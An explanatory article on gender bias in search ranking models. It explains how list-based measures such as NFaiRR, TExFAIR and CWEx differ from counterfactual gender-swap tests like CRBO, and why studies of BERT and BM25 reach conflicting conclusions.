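# Gender bias in ranking models and in the ranked lists they return: how the two are measured and why they diverge

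## How a ranking model works and the two places where bias can lie

Gender bias in search is the tendency of a search system to favour text about one gender when nothing in the user's question calls for it. Researchers look for it in both the list of results and the ranking model, the function that puts the results in order. To check the list, they count the male and female wording and note how near the top it appears. To check the model, they change the gender of a text, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model still treats the text the same way. The two checks can give conflicting results. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, ran both on four ranking models. The model with the most skewed lists was also, by a narrow margin, the one whose rankings changed least when they swapped the genders throughout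 the collection.

### From a query to a ranked list

A query is the text a user types. A document is what a system returns, such as a web page, an email or, in most experiments on gender, a short passage. The collection is all the documents available to the system. For each query q, a ranking model (or ranker) gives a document d a relevance score s(q, d), a number meant to be higher the better d answers q. Sorting the documents by score produces the ranked list. Much of the research on gender uses MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million passages that comes with questions from the logs of the search engine Bing.

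Running an accurate model over millions of documents for every query would take too long. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, explain that almost all large systems therefore use two stages. A fast ranker scans the whole collection and fetches several hundred or a few thousand candidates, and a slower, more accurate re-ranker reorders them. The re-ranker cannot add a document that the first stage missed, so the gender make-up of the candidates limits that of the final list.

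The usual first stage in these experiments is BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\,\in\,q\,\cap\,d}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here f_t is the number of times the word t occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF(t) is a weight that grows with the rarity of t, and k₁ and b are constants that the engineer sets. The sum covers only words that the query and the document share, so a pronoun that is absent from the query can affect the score only through the document's length. If the query contains neither "he" nor "she", swapping one for the other in the document doesn't change the score, because each is one word.

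A dense retriever, or bi-encoder, uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into separate vectors (lists of numbers). A document's score is usually the dot product of its vector and the query's. Since a document's vector does not depend on the query, the system can compute it in advance, which makes dense retrievers fast enough for the first stage. They can also match texts that share no words, such as a search for "computer" and a page about a "PC". But a document's vector depends on all its words, including pronouns, so changing "she" to "he" can change the document's score for a query about nursing.

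A cross-encoder joins the query and the document into one text and runs it through the network. This gives a finer comparison, but the system can compute nothing ahead of time, so engineers use cross-encoders as re-rankers. Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* that supervised neural models of this sort remain the standard in production. In one of their tests, on web questions from 2019, the small cross-encoder MiniLM reordered BM25's top 100 passages and raised the nDCG of the first ten from 0.497 to 0.732. nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top.

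Large language models can also re-rank documents when given instructions in plain language. In pointwise ranking, the model judges one document at a time, and the score is either the probability that it answers "yes" to a question about relevance or a grade from 0 to 3. In pairwise ranking, it compares two documents at a time, and the number of comparisons needed to cover every pair grows with the square of the number of candidates. In listwise ranking, the prompt contains many documents at once. With the template in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025), the passages are numbered and the model is told to return only the numbers, all of them, in descending order of relevance. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (2025) points out that listwise ranking produces an order without explicit relevance scores. This complicates any definition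 of bias that starts from s(q, d).

### Where a skew comes from

A BM25 search for "nurse" returns far more female than male wording. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) attribute this mainly to the collection, where documents that mention nurses also tend to contain female-related words, and to how ranking models estimate relevance. If a model only matches words, the collection alone is enough to produce the skew. Suppose 1,000 passages mention nurses, 800 of them with "she" and 200 with "he". If the passages are otherwise alike, a formula that ignores pronouns will return about eight passages with "she" in the first ten results.

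The query can also skew the results. Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*, describe experiments with pseudo-relevance feedback, a technique that takes words from the first results, adds them to the query and searches again. It added "she", "mother" and "her", among other words, to the query "Cult Lifestyles", and such expansions made the results more skewed. Users also add gender to queries themselves, and then a list skewed toward that gender is what they want. Raj and colleagues, whose study the same survey covers, found about 4.7 million cases in Bing's logs where someone repeated a query with a gendered term added, such as changing "NCAA scores" to "NCAA women's scores".

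A neural ranker learns from pairs of queries and documents that people have marked as relevant, so bias in these labels can pass into its scores. It is unclear how strong this bias is. In one analysis of MS MARCO that Seyedsalehi and colleagues review, passages marked relevant to queries about women expressed more anxiety and sadness, while passages for queries about men expressed more anger, achievement and power. But those queries were already about women or men, so the finding may reflect the available text more than the people who labelled it. Krieg and colleagues tested the labelling directly by asking crowdworkers to rate the relevance of documents that came in a male and a female version. The crowdworkers tended to give higher ratings to the version that fitted the stereotype, such as the female version for housework, but the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant.

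After training, the labels affect rankings only through the model's scoring function, which also reflects what the model learned from the much larger body of text used in pre-training. Rekabsaz and Schedl note that pre-trained word vectors strongly associate "nurse" and "housekeeper" with "she" and "woman". A neural ranker that starts from such vectors may add a gender preference that neither the query nor the collection contains.

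*Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) made an earlier attempt to separate these contributions, for political bias in Twitter searches. It defines input bias as the average political leaning of all tweets that match a query, output bias as the leaning of the ranked list with more weight on the top places, and ranking bias as output bias minus input bias. This method suits a commercial search engine whose formula outsiders cannot inspect, but it does not show how the ranker responds to the attribute being studied. If the passages about male nurses answered the query better, a ranker with no sensitivity to gender would still move them up, and the subtraction would give a ranking bias towards men.

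### The two definitions

Output bias is the imbalance between genders in the ranked list, whatever caused it. Let L = (d₁, …, d_k) be the list that a ranker returns for a query. Its output bias, B(L), depends only on the gendered wording of the documents and their positions. Researchers have proposed several formulas for B. Under any of them, two systems that return the same list get the same value, even if one is a word-matcher and the other a neural network.

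Intrinsic bias is a property of the scoring function. Take a document and write d_m, d_f and d_n for versions of it with male, female and neutral wording that match in every other respect, much as Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, do for dense retrievers. On a query where gender is irrelevant, a ranker has no intrinsic bias if

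$$s(q,d_m)=s(q,d_f)=s(q,d_n)$$

for every such document. A ranker that met this condition on all such queries would be gender-blind, which is an idealisation. Any gap between the scores counts as intrinsic bias, in whichever direction it runs. Averages over many queries can hide it: a model that favoured male text for "CEO" and female text for "nurse" by equal amounts would have an average gap of zero.

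The size of a gap is also hard to compare between models, because their scores lie on different scales. A difference of 0.1 might reorder the whole list in one model and change nothing in another. Ranks are easier to compare, and they are all that a listwise language model outputs. For such a model, the definition must compare the rank d_m gets among a fixed set of other candidates with the rank d_f gets when it replaces d_m and the prompt is run again. "All else being equal" must then include the document's place in the prompt, since models tend to make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt. Ebrahimi and colleagues give this effect as one reason listwise ranking struggles with long lists.

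In the "nurse" example, BM25 gives "the nurse finished her shift" and "the nurse finished his shift" the same score, so its intrinsic bias for that query is zero, even though the list it returns is heavily female. A neural ranker could return the same list but score the two sentences differently, and nobody could detect that difference from the list alone.

The phrase "intrinsic bias" has two other uses in the literature. Rekabsaz and Schedl use "intrinsic bias in collections" to mean the uneven content of the documents. In wider research on language processing, it usually refers to the geometry of word vectors, for example whether male words lie closer to words about careers and female words closer to words about family. Researchers in that field contrast it with "extrinsic" bias, a gap in how well an application works for different groups. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with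 Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared the two across hundreds of trained models, on hate-speech detection and on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and found no reliable correlation.

One objection is that the vector measures and the application tests often concerned different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, aligned the words behind the two kinds of measure and found moderate to high correlations with some application tests but little or no correlation with others. Even then, the correlations are too inconsistent for the geometry of a model's vectors to reliably predict its behaviour. From here on, "intrinsic bias" refers only to the ranker's response to gender, "representation bias" to gender associations inside a model's vectors, and "skewed collection"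 to an uneven collection.

### Queries, word lists and the binary treatment of gender

A gap in scores is a fault only when gender is irrelevant to the answer. For the query "ovarian cancer", documents about women should come first. Chen and colleagues argue that for "how to become CEO", whether otherwise identical text uses male, female or neutral wording should not affect its ranking. Researchers therefore test rankers on non-gendered queries, which neither name nor imply a gender. Implied gender is harder to rule out, because a query such as "pregnancy nutrition tips" contains no gendered word but plainly concerns women.

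Rekabsaz and Schedl built a set of non-gendered queries that later studies reuse. They ran seven rankers on questions from MS MARCO, pooled the queries whose results leaned furthest towards either gender, and asked three crowdworkers to classify each of the 3,924 that remained. A majority agreed on 3,750 of them: 1,765 non-gendered (such as "what is the meaning of resurrect"), 1,202 male, 742 female and 41 with other or multiple genders. Because the queries were chosen for their extreme results, their skew is a poor guide to that of ordinary searches. A smaller set contains 215 queries for which annotators agreed that biased results would be socially harmful, such as "how important is a governor?". Queries in both sets can still carry gender associations. "Nurse", for example, is a useful test because it has such associations but names no gender, so it would count as non-gendered.

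Most researchers use fixed lists of gendered terms to classify text as male or female. Rekabsaz and Schedl's list has 32 words for each gender, such as "she", "woman" and "her" against "he", "man" and "him"; other lists include first names. Counting listed words takes little computation and is easy to check, but it misses a lot. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about a nine-year-old patient who arrives with "his mother", who has trouble managing her son's hair. The male and female words cancel out, so the passage counts as neutral although it is about a boy. Klasnja and colleagues, as summarised by Seyedsalehi and colleagues, changed the word lists slightly and got noticeably different amounts of bias. Researchers use these word lists both to measure bias in ranked lists and to swap the gender of documents, so missing words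 can distort either measurement.

These studies thus define gender by a text's wording, rather than by the gender of its subject or author. By subject, a biography of Marie Curie would be female no matter how many men it mentions. The studies also nearly always treat gender as binary. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that this neglects the broad meaning of gender, but justify it on practical grounds. Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that systems built on two categories fail non-binary and transgender users, which could have serious consequences in areas such as health information. The experiments compare male, female and neutral wording, so they don't show how rankers treat text about people outside the two gender categories.

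## Measuring the gender balance of a ranked list

Researchers measure output bias by scoring how gendered each document in a list is and combining the scores into one number. The formulas differ most in whether they let male and female words cancel out within a document, documents cancel out within a list, or lists cancel out across queries, and this can change which of two rankers looks more biased.

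### Rank bias and average rank bias

Rekabsaz and Schedl begin with the male and female "magnitude" of a document. In their Boolean version, the male magnitude is 1 if the document contains any word from the male list and 0 if it contains none. The term-frequency version adds up the logarithms of the counts:

$$\mathrm{mag}_m(d)=\sum_{w\,\in\,G_m}\log \#(w,d)$$

Here G_m is the list of male terms and #(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in d. The logarithm keeps a passage that repeats "he" twenty times from dominating the rest. As written, the formula also gives no weight to a word that occurs once, because log 1 is 0. The female magnitude is computed the same way from the female list.

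Rank bias is the average difference between the two magnitudes over the first t documents:

$$\mathrm{RaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(\mathrm{mag}_m(d_i)-\mathrm{mag}_f(d_i)\big)$$

A positive value means the list leans male and a negative value means it leans female. The order of the t documents makes no difference. Average rank bias brings the order in by computing rank bias at every cut-off from 1 to t and taking the mean:

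$$\mathrm{ARaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\mathrm{RaB}_x(q)$$

The first document is included in all of these averages, and each later document is included in one fewer, down to one for the last. In a list of four, the documents therefore have weights of about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, in rank order.

A ranker's overall score is the signed mean over all queries, so a ranker whose lists are strongly male for half the queries and equally strongly female for the other half scores zero. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that their average ignores how the values are spread across queries. They also don't adjust for gender skew in the collection. Comparisons between rankers on the same documents are still valid, but a ranker that chose passages at random wouldn't necessarily score zero.

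### NFaiRR

Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, proposed a measure without a sign, the normalised fairness of retrieval results, or NFaiRR. It starts from a neutrality score for each document. If a document contains m male and f female terms, its neutrality is

$$\omega(d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m+f\le\tau\\[4pt] 1-\left|\dfrac{m}{m+f}-\dfrac12\right|-\left|\dfrac{f}{m+f}-\dfrac12\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

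A document with six female and four male terms scores 0.8, and one whose gendered terms all belong to one gender scores 0. The threshold τ, set to 1, is meant to reduce noise, but it means that a passage whose only gendered term is a single "he" counts as fully neutral, while adding a second "he" drops the score to 0. The word list has 158 terms for each gender, including first names that were given to that gender at least 75% of the time in US births.

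The next step adds up the neutrality scores, with less weight further down the list, and divides by the best total that anyone could get by reordering a background set of documents:

$$\mathrm{NFaiRR}(q)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\omega(d_i)/\log_2(1+i)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ordering}}$$

The background set might be BM25's top 200 passages or the whole collection. A score of 1 is the fairest possible and 0 the least fair, so the scale runs the opposite way to rank bias. NFaiRR doesn't show which gender a list favours. It also scores documents that mention no gender as highly as documents that mention both equally.

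### TExFAIR

Under NFaiRR, male and female words can balance only inside a single document. Abolghasemi and colleagues object that a list can be balanced as a whole even if each document in it is one-sided, and they designed TExFAIR (term exposure-based fairness) to give credit for that. They define the exposure of a term t as

$$\mathrm{TE}(t,q)=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d_r)/|d_r|}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

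where tf(t, d_r) is how often the term occurs in the document at rank r and |d_r| is that document's length. One "she" in a passage of 20 words therefore counts as much as five in a passage of 100. Adding up the exposure of all male terms and of all female terms gives each gender's share of the total, p_m and p_f. The score is then

$$\mathrm{TExFAIR}(q)=1-D\,\Big(\big|p_m-\tfrac12\big|+\big|p_f-\tfrac12\big|\Big)$$

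The factor D is the share of the position weights that falls on documents with at least one gendered term. Without D, a list of nine passages with no gendered words followed by one that contains "he" once would get the worst possible score, 0, because all its gendered exposure is male. With D, which is about 0.06 for this list, the score is 0.94. Abolghasemi and colleagues found that without this factor, the scores changed sharply with the number of results they examined.

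### Three short lists worked by hand

Suppose a search for "who is the best football player" returns four passages of 100 words, each with five gendered terms, either all male or all female. In one possible list, all four passages are about men, while in another they alternate between men and women, starting with men.

Every passage has a neutrality of 0, so NFaiRR is 0 for both lists, whatever the order.

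TExFAIR gives the four positions weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431, which add up to 2.562. The passages have the same length and the same number of gendered terms, so only their positions matter. In the all-male list, the male share is 1 and the female share is 0. Their distances from one half add up to 1, so TExFAIR is 0. In the alternating list, the male share is (1 + 0.5)/2.562, or 0.586, and the female share is 0.414. The distances add up to 0.17, so TExFAIR is 0.83. It is below 1 because the male passages have the better positions.

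For comparison, a third list has three neutral passages followed by a male one. The NFaiRR value is calculated on the assumption that the best possible list is entirely neutral.

| List | Average rank bias (Boolean) | NFaiRR | TExFAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male, male, male | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Male, female, male, female | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Neutral, neutral, neutral, male | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

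NFaiRR gives the first two lists equally bad scores, and TExFAIR gives the last two almost equally good scores. Which scoring is more sensible depends on how people read the results. Someone who opens only the first result of the alternating list reads about a man, while someone who opens all four reads about both men and women.

### Is BERT more biased than BM25?

Rekabsaz and Schedl compared BM25 with four older neural models and two re-rankers built on BERT, a pre-trained language model, using the 1,765 non-gendered queries. All seven returned male-leaning results. At a cut-off of ten documents, the term-frequency version of rank bias was 0.076 for BM25, 0.096 for BERT-Base and 0.090 for BERT-Large. Across all measures and cut-offs, the neural models were more male-leaning than BM25, with a handful of exceptions. Starting the four older neural models from pre-trained word vectors instead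 of random ones usually made their results more male-leaning. Rekabsaz and Schedl concluded that neural rankers intensify gender bias, though they reported no significance tests.

Four years later, Abolghasemi and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the same collection and nominally the same query set (they give its size as 1,756). BERT's lists were fairer than BM25's by NFaiRR, scoring 0.7790 against 0.7227. All ten neural models they tested beat BM25 on this measure by statistically significant margins. On TExFAIR, BERT's lead was smaller (0.7584 against 0.7475), and the lead of one other re-ranker, MiniLM, was no longer significant.

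Both results can be right, because male and female leanings cancel out when rank bias is averaged across queries, but not when NFaiRR is. In a hypothetical example with two queries and four results per query, BM25 returns an all-male list for one query and an all-female list for the other. BERT returns four neutral passages for one, and two neutral passages followed by two male ones for the other. BERT leans more towards one gender, with an average Boolean rank bias of 0.25 towards men against zero for BM25. But its lists are also more neutral, with an NFaiRR of 0.82 against 0 for BM25.

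The choice of measure can also change which method appears less biased on real data. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training a small BERT model to return less gendered text, applying both measures to the same rankings for the 215 socially sensitive queries. Their own method scored better on NFaiRR (0.968 against 0.941), but the rival method scored better on average rank bias (0.008 against 0.015).

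The formulas may not explain all of the conflict between the 2020 and 2024 results, because the rankers also differed. Rekabsaz and Schedl used BERT models fine-tuned by Nogueira and colleagues to reorder BM25's top 200 passages, with BM25's constants set to k₁ = 0.6 and b = 0.8. Abolghasemi and colleagues used a different trained version of BERT, from the sentence-transformers library, to reorder the top 1,000. They took their first-stage rankers from the Pyserini toolkit and do not list BM25's constants. They also used the longer word list from 2021.

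A bias result for "BERT" applies to one trained version of the model, because differences in training can change the result considerably. *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases* (SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2022) reports average rank bias for five small neural re-rankers before any attempt to reduce it. On the 215 sensitive queries, the values ranged from −0.031 (leaning female) for BERT-Tiny to 0.030 (leaning male) for DistilRoBERTa. On the 1,765 queries, all five leaned male, with values between 0.065 and 0.086. Bigdeli and colleagues trained their own BERT-Tiny and reported 0.036 for it on the 215 queries. If both papers kept the sign, the same pre-trained model leaned in opposite directions when trained separately for the two papers.

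The query set may also have made BM25 look worse in 2024, because BM25 was one of the seven rankers whose skewed results were used to choose the queries. A model not used in the selection would tend to look more moderate on those queries, even if it was no fairer in general. Rekabsaz and colleagues measured an NFaiRR of 0.786 for BM25 and about 0.85 for two small BERT models on the 215 queries, which come from the same pool. On 30 queries from a standard retrieval benchmark, which were not chosen for skew, they measured 0.984 for BM25 and 0.967 and 0.974 for the BERT models. BERT's advantage did not carry over to the benchmark, but the queries are too few and the gaps too small to show that BM25 is fairer.

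Accuracy is another possible explanation. Rekabsaz and colleagues attribute BM25's low score on the 215 queries to noisier results. If the passages that answer these queries are mostly neutral, a better ranker will return more neutral text without treating gender any differently. To examine the link between accuracy and neutrality, they moved the passages marked as relevant to the top of each list. This raised BM25's NFaiRR by 0.023 on the 215 queries, as expected under this explanation, but lowered every model's score on the other 30, and they drew no general conclusion.

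### How far the measures agree on individual queries

Averages over a whole query set hide much of the disagreement between NFaiRR and TExFAIR. Abolghasemi and colleagues correlated the two measures query by query for eleven rankers on two query sets, and found correlations from 0.34 to 0.55. One measure therefore accounts for between 12% and 30% of the variation in the other. The two measures also place BERT, MiniLM and TinyBERT in opposite orders on the 215 sensitive queries, with BERT first under NFaiRR and TinyBERT first under TExFAIR. The gaps are small, but a developer choosing between the three models would pick a different one depending on the measure.

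Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, compared NFaiRR with both versions of average rank bias. They ran BM25 on the 1,765 queries, sorted the queries from most to least biased under each measure, and cut each ordering into four equal groups. They then counted how many queries fell in the same group under two measures. For the middle groups, the overlap between NFaiRR and average rank bias was only about 50%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The overlap was higher for the most and least biased queries. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident about extreme cases under any of these measures, but a method that reduces bias under one measure may not reduce it under another.

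Klasnja and colleagues also correlated the measures with counts of many kinds of words from a text-analysis tool. References to men had the strongest correlation with all three measures, and for NFaiRR, references to women were not among the top five. They suggest that NFaiRR may itself be biased, but the formula gives little support for this, since exchanging m and f leaves the score unchanged. A more likely reason is that the retrieved text contains more male words than female words, so lists differ mostly in how many male words they have.

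### Replacing the word list with a language model

All of these measures depend on a list of gendered terms. Mousavian and colleagues instead have a large language model read each document and label it male, female or neutral. The prompt tells the model to consider how often gendered terms occur, but also whether the document gives balanced information about both genders. From these labels they compute class-wise weighted exposure, or CWEx:

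$$\mathrm{CWEx}=\alpha\,E_{\text{neutral}}-(1-\alpha)\,\big|E_{\text{male}}-E_{\text{female}}\big|$$

Each E is the share of the position weights that goes to documents with that label, and α sets how much neutral text matters compared with balance between the genders. Scores run from α − 1 to α, and a higher score means a fairer list. With α at 0.5, the three lists in the table above score −0.50, −0.09 and 0.33, so CWEx distinguishes all three.

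The labels can capture what counting misses. For example, the language model correctly labelled the passage about the boy and his mother as male. Word lists can also miss names. The study's guidelines for human annotators include a sentence calling Elon Musk a billionaire entrepreneur as an example of a male document. The sentence contains no pronoun, and a word list without "Elon" would make it neutral. Under the same guidelines, annotators were to ignore words such as "nurse", "soldier" and "jewelry", which have gender associations but don't name a gender. The human labels therefore record whom a text is explicitly about, but not the stereotypes it conveys without mentioning men or women.

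Mousavian and colleagues tested the labels against human judgement on two datasets, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On Grep-BiasIR, which contains 708 documents for queries about gender stereotypes, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.858 when prompted to give its reasoning, while NFaiRR's neutrality score reached 0.270. The second dataset contains 893 passages that rankers had returned from MS MARCO. The best model on it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a kappa of 0.572, compared with 0.387 for the neutrality score. Llama agreed with the human labels about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other (0.575 on a related scale).

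The advantage on real search results is uncertain because it depends on the prompt. The model that scored 0.572 did so with one worked example in its prompt. It scored 0.218 with no example and 0.275 with three, both well below the word list. GPT-4o also fell below the word list with two of its four prompts. The comparison also disadvantages the word list, because it counts a passage as neutral only if its neutrality is exactly 1. A passage with ten male terms and nine female ones is therefore counted as non-neutral. Newer language models may be less sensitive to the prompt than these two, which date from 2024, but anyone using CWEx would need to check the labels against human ones first.

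Mousavian and colleagues also used the human labels to score four rankers on 20 queries from each of the older query sets. BM25 came last on both sets for every value of α they tried. The best of the three re-rankers varied. On the non-gendered queries, MiniLM was best with α at 0.2 or 0.5, BERT was best at 0.7, and TinyBERT scored best on NFaiRR.

These scores also show how much of the imbalance cancels out when researchers average across queries. The paper gives CWEx for several values of α, so one can solve for the metric's two parts. On the non-gendered queries, neutral passages received about 48% of the exposure in BM25's lists and 59% in BERT's. Within a typical list, the gap between male and female exposure was about 0.29 for BM25 and 0.26 for BERT. But the paper separately reports overall gaps of only 0.03 for BM25 and 0.01 for BERT, which makes sense if male-leaning and female-leaning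 lists largely offset each other. The sample is too small to settle the dispute about BERT and BM25, but it suggests that a signed average such as rank bias can miss most of the imbalance a user would meet in a single search.

### What a list cannot reveal about its cause

Even with better labels and formulas, a measure of gender balance describes only the list, and some imbalance would appear under any ranker. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (Fabris, Purpura and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a measure that links results to queries. The measure uses word vectors to estimate how male or female the language of each query and each list is, then fits a line across all the queries. A steep upward slope means that queries with female-associated words get results with female-associated words, and likewise for male-associated words.

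They tried this on about 528,000 news documents and 249 queries. Random retrieval gave a slope near zero. A perfect search engine, which returned only documents that human assessors had marked as relevant, gave a positive slope. Some of that slope is unavoidable, since documents that answer a question about osteoporosis will often discuss women. Fabris and colleagues therefore compare each ranker with the perfect engine. BM25 and two other word-matching rankers had slopes close to the perfect engine's. Three rankers that averaged word vectors had steeper slopes, and two neural networks trained on top of such vectors reduced the effect.

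Using a perfect list as the baseline requires thorough relevance labels. MS MARCO has on average only 1.06 passages marked relevant per query, as SeyedSalehi and colleagues note, so nobody can build a perfect list from its labels. Rekabsaz and colleagues instead use random order as the baseline. They take BM25's top 200 passages for each query and calculate the average NFaiRR that shuffling them would give. If a ranker scores below that value on the same passages, the shortfall must come from how it orders them.

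On the 215 sensitive queries, random order scores 0.948 and every standard ranker scores lower. Part of this gap probably arises because the queries were chosen for their gendered top results, since on the 30 benchmark queries BM25 scores 0.984, close to the 0.987 for random order. Even a real gap does not show that a ranker responds to gender. BM25 ignores "he" and "she" unless they appear in the query, yet on the 215 queries it scores lower than every other model that Rekabsaz and colleagues list, except a BM25 variant that expands the query. The two BERT models score closer to random order, but any word in a passage can affect where they rank it. To find out whether the gendered words do, a researcher has to change them and rank the passages again.

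## Comparing rankings before and after swapping gender across a collection

Abolghasemi and colleagues made this change across the whole of MS MARCO at once. Their test has four steps:

1. Replace every gendered term in every passage with its opposite-gender counterpart. "He" becomes "she", "son" becomes "daughter", and a male first name becomes a female one.
2. Run the same queries on the altered collection, without changing the queries.
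3. For each query, compare the ranker's original top ten with its new top ten. A passage and its altered version count as the same document.
4. Average the similarity over all queries.

The result is the counterfactually-estimated rank-biased overlap (CRBO). A value of 1 means the swap left the rankings unchanged, as it should with a gender-blind ranker.

### Swapping the words

The swap comes from research on word vectors. To weaken the gender associations in these vectors, Lu and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of the training text to the original. This doubled the text and gave it unnatural statistics, since almost every word then occurred an even number of times. In *It's All in the Name* (2019), Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues instead swapped each document in place with a probability of one half. Abolghasemi and colleagues use the technique for measurement and swap every document.

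Some words have no single counterpart. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so replacing every "her" with the same word would not correctly turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". Both teams use software that labels parts of speech to tell the two uses apart.

Names are harder to swap, but if only the pronouns change, "Tom" ends up as "she". Lu and colleagues avoided this by not swapping words that refer to a named person, but then a passage about Tom, the powerful executive, stays male. Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired the 2,500 most common names of each gender in US records, matching them on frequency and on how exclusively each is used for one gender. Frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", which both men and women use, and exclusivity alone could pair "James" with the much rarer "Sybil". They also used software to recognise when words such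 as "Rose" and "Mark" are names.

Abolghasemi and colleagues use the much shorter list that Rekabsaz and colleagues used for NFaiRR. They replace a listed name with one listed for the opposite gender, but don't explain how they pair the names or whether they check that a word really is a name. Names not on the list stay the same, so a passage can end up with a male name and female pronouns. If "John" became "Mary", a passage about John Lennon would be about a Mary Lennon, and a neural ranker might lower the passage's score because the name no longer matched a famous person. The experiment has no control that replaces "John" with another male name, which would show how much of the change is unrelated to gender.

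### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare ranked lists that may be incomplete or have only some members in common. For two lists, let A_d be the agreement at depth d, meaning the share of the first d results that both lists contain. Then

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

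The constant p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. A value of p = 0.9 corresponds to a reader who compares ten results on average (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*). Abolghasemi and colleagues use this value because they look at the top ten results.

Suppose a query returns passages A, B, C and D before the swap, and B, A, C and E after it.

| Depth | Passages in both lists | Agreement | Weight | Product |
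|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.055 |

The products add up to 0.226. Two identical lists of four would score only 0.344, because the formula sums over infinitely many depths and the first four have about a third of the weight. Corsi and Urbano explain that the usual solution is to extrapolate by assuming that the agreement at the last visible depth holds at every later depth. Multiplying the remaining weight of 0.656 by that agreement, 0.75, adds 0.492 and brings the score to 0.718.

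For lists of ten, a plain sum cannot exceed 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.651. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, give a formula for a score that assumes the lists share nothing beyond the visible results, and it gives two identical lists of ten 0.856. The published CRBO values lie between 0.95 and 0.98, so Abolghasemi and colleagues must have either extrapolated or compared longer lists, but their paper doesn't state which. A plain sum would need at least 36 results per list to reach their highest value.

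With p set to 0.9, swapping two neighbouring results in the top ten lowers CRBO by the same amount whether it is computed over long lists or extrapolated from ten results. The drop is 0.1 for the first and second results, 0.045 for the second and third, 0.027 for the third and fourth, and 0.005 for the ninth and tenth. But if the eleventh passage displaces the tenth, CRBO drops by 0.004 with long lists and by 0.039 with extrapolation, which assumes from that one mismatch that a tenth of all later results differ. CRBO values from two studies may therefore not be comparable even if both use the same p.

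### Results for four rankers

The published table of results has a labelling error. Its TExFAIR and NFaiRR scores for the non-gendered queries are the ones that the paper's main results give for the 215 sensitive queries, and vice versa. Abolghasemi's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (2026), reprints the table with the same headings. The main results probably have the right labels, because Mousavian and colleagues report almost identical accuracy for BM25 on each query set. It is unclear whether the CRBO values are also mislabelled.

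The table below keeps each CRBO value with the list scores printed beside it in the source, and the discussion depends on that pairing being correct. For BERT on the non-gendered queries, the TExFAIR score used here is 0.7584, from the main results. The source's CRBO table gives 0.7629, which is the main results' score for a different model, UniCOIL.

| Query set | Ranker | NFaiRR | TExFAIR | CRBO |
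|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | BM25 | 0.8069 | 0.8454 | 0.9733 |
| Sensitive | BERT | 0.8896 | 0.8807 | 0.9506 |
| Sensitive | MiniLM | 0.8863 | 0.8865 | 0.9597 |
| Sensitive | TinyBERT | 0.8848 | 0.8952 | 0.9519 |
| Non-gendered | BM25 | 0.7227 | 0.7475 | 0.9761 |
| Non-gendered | BERT | 0.7790 | 0.7584 | 0.9735 |
| Non-gendered | MiniLM | 0.7702 | 0.7516 | 0.9753 |
| Non-gendered | TinyBERT | 0.7799 | 0.7645 | 0.9714 |

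On both query sets, BM25 returns the least fair lists by both measures and has the highest CRBO. This is true whichever order of the headings is correct.

Fairer lists don't go with a higher CRBO among the three re-rankers either. On the non-gendered queries, ordering all four models by CRBO exactly reverses their order by TExFAIR or NFaiRR. This is weak evidence of a real trade-off, because four models would fall in exactly reverse order on any one measure by chance one time in 24, and the reversal is no longer exact if the CRBO values belong to the other query set.

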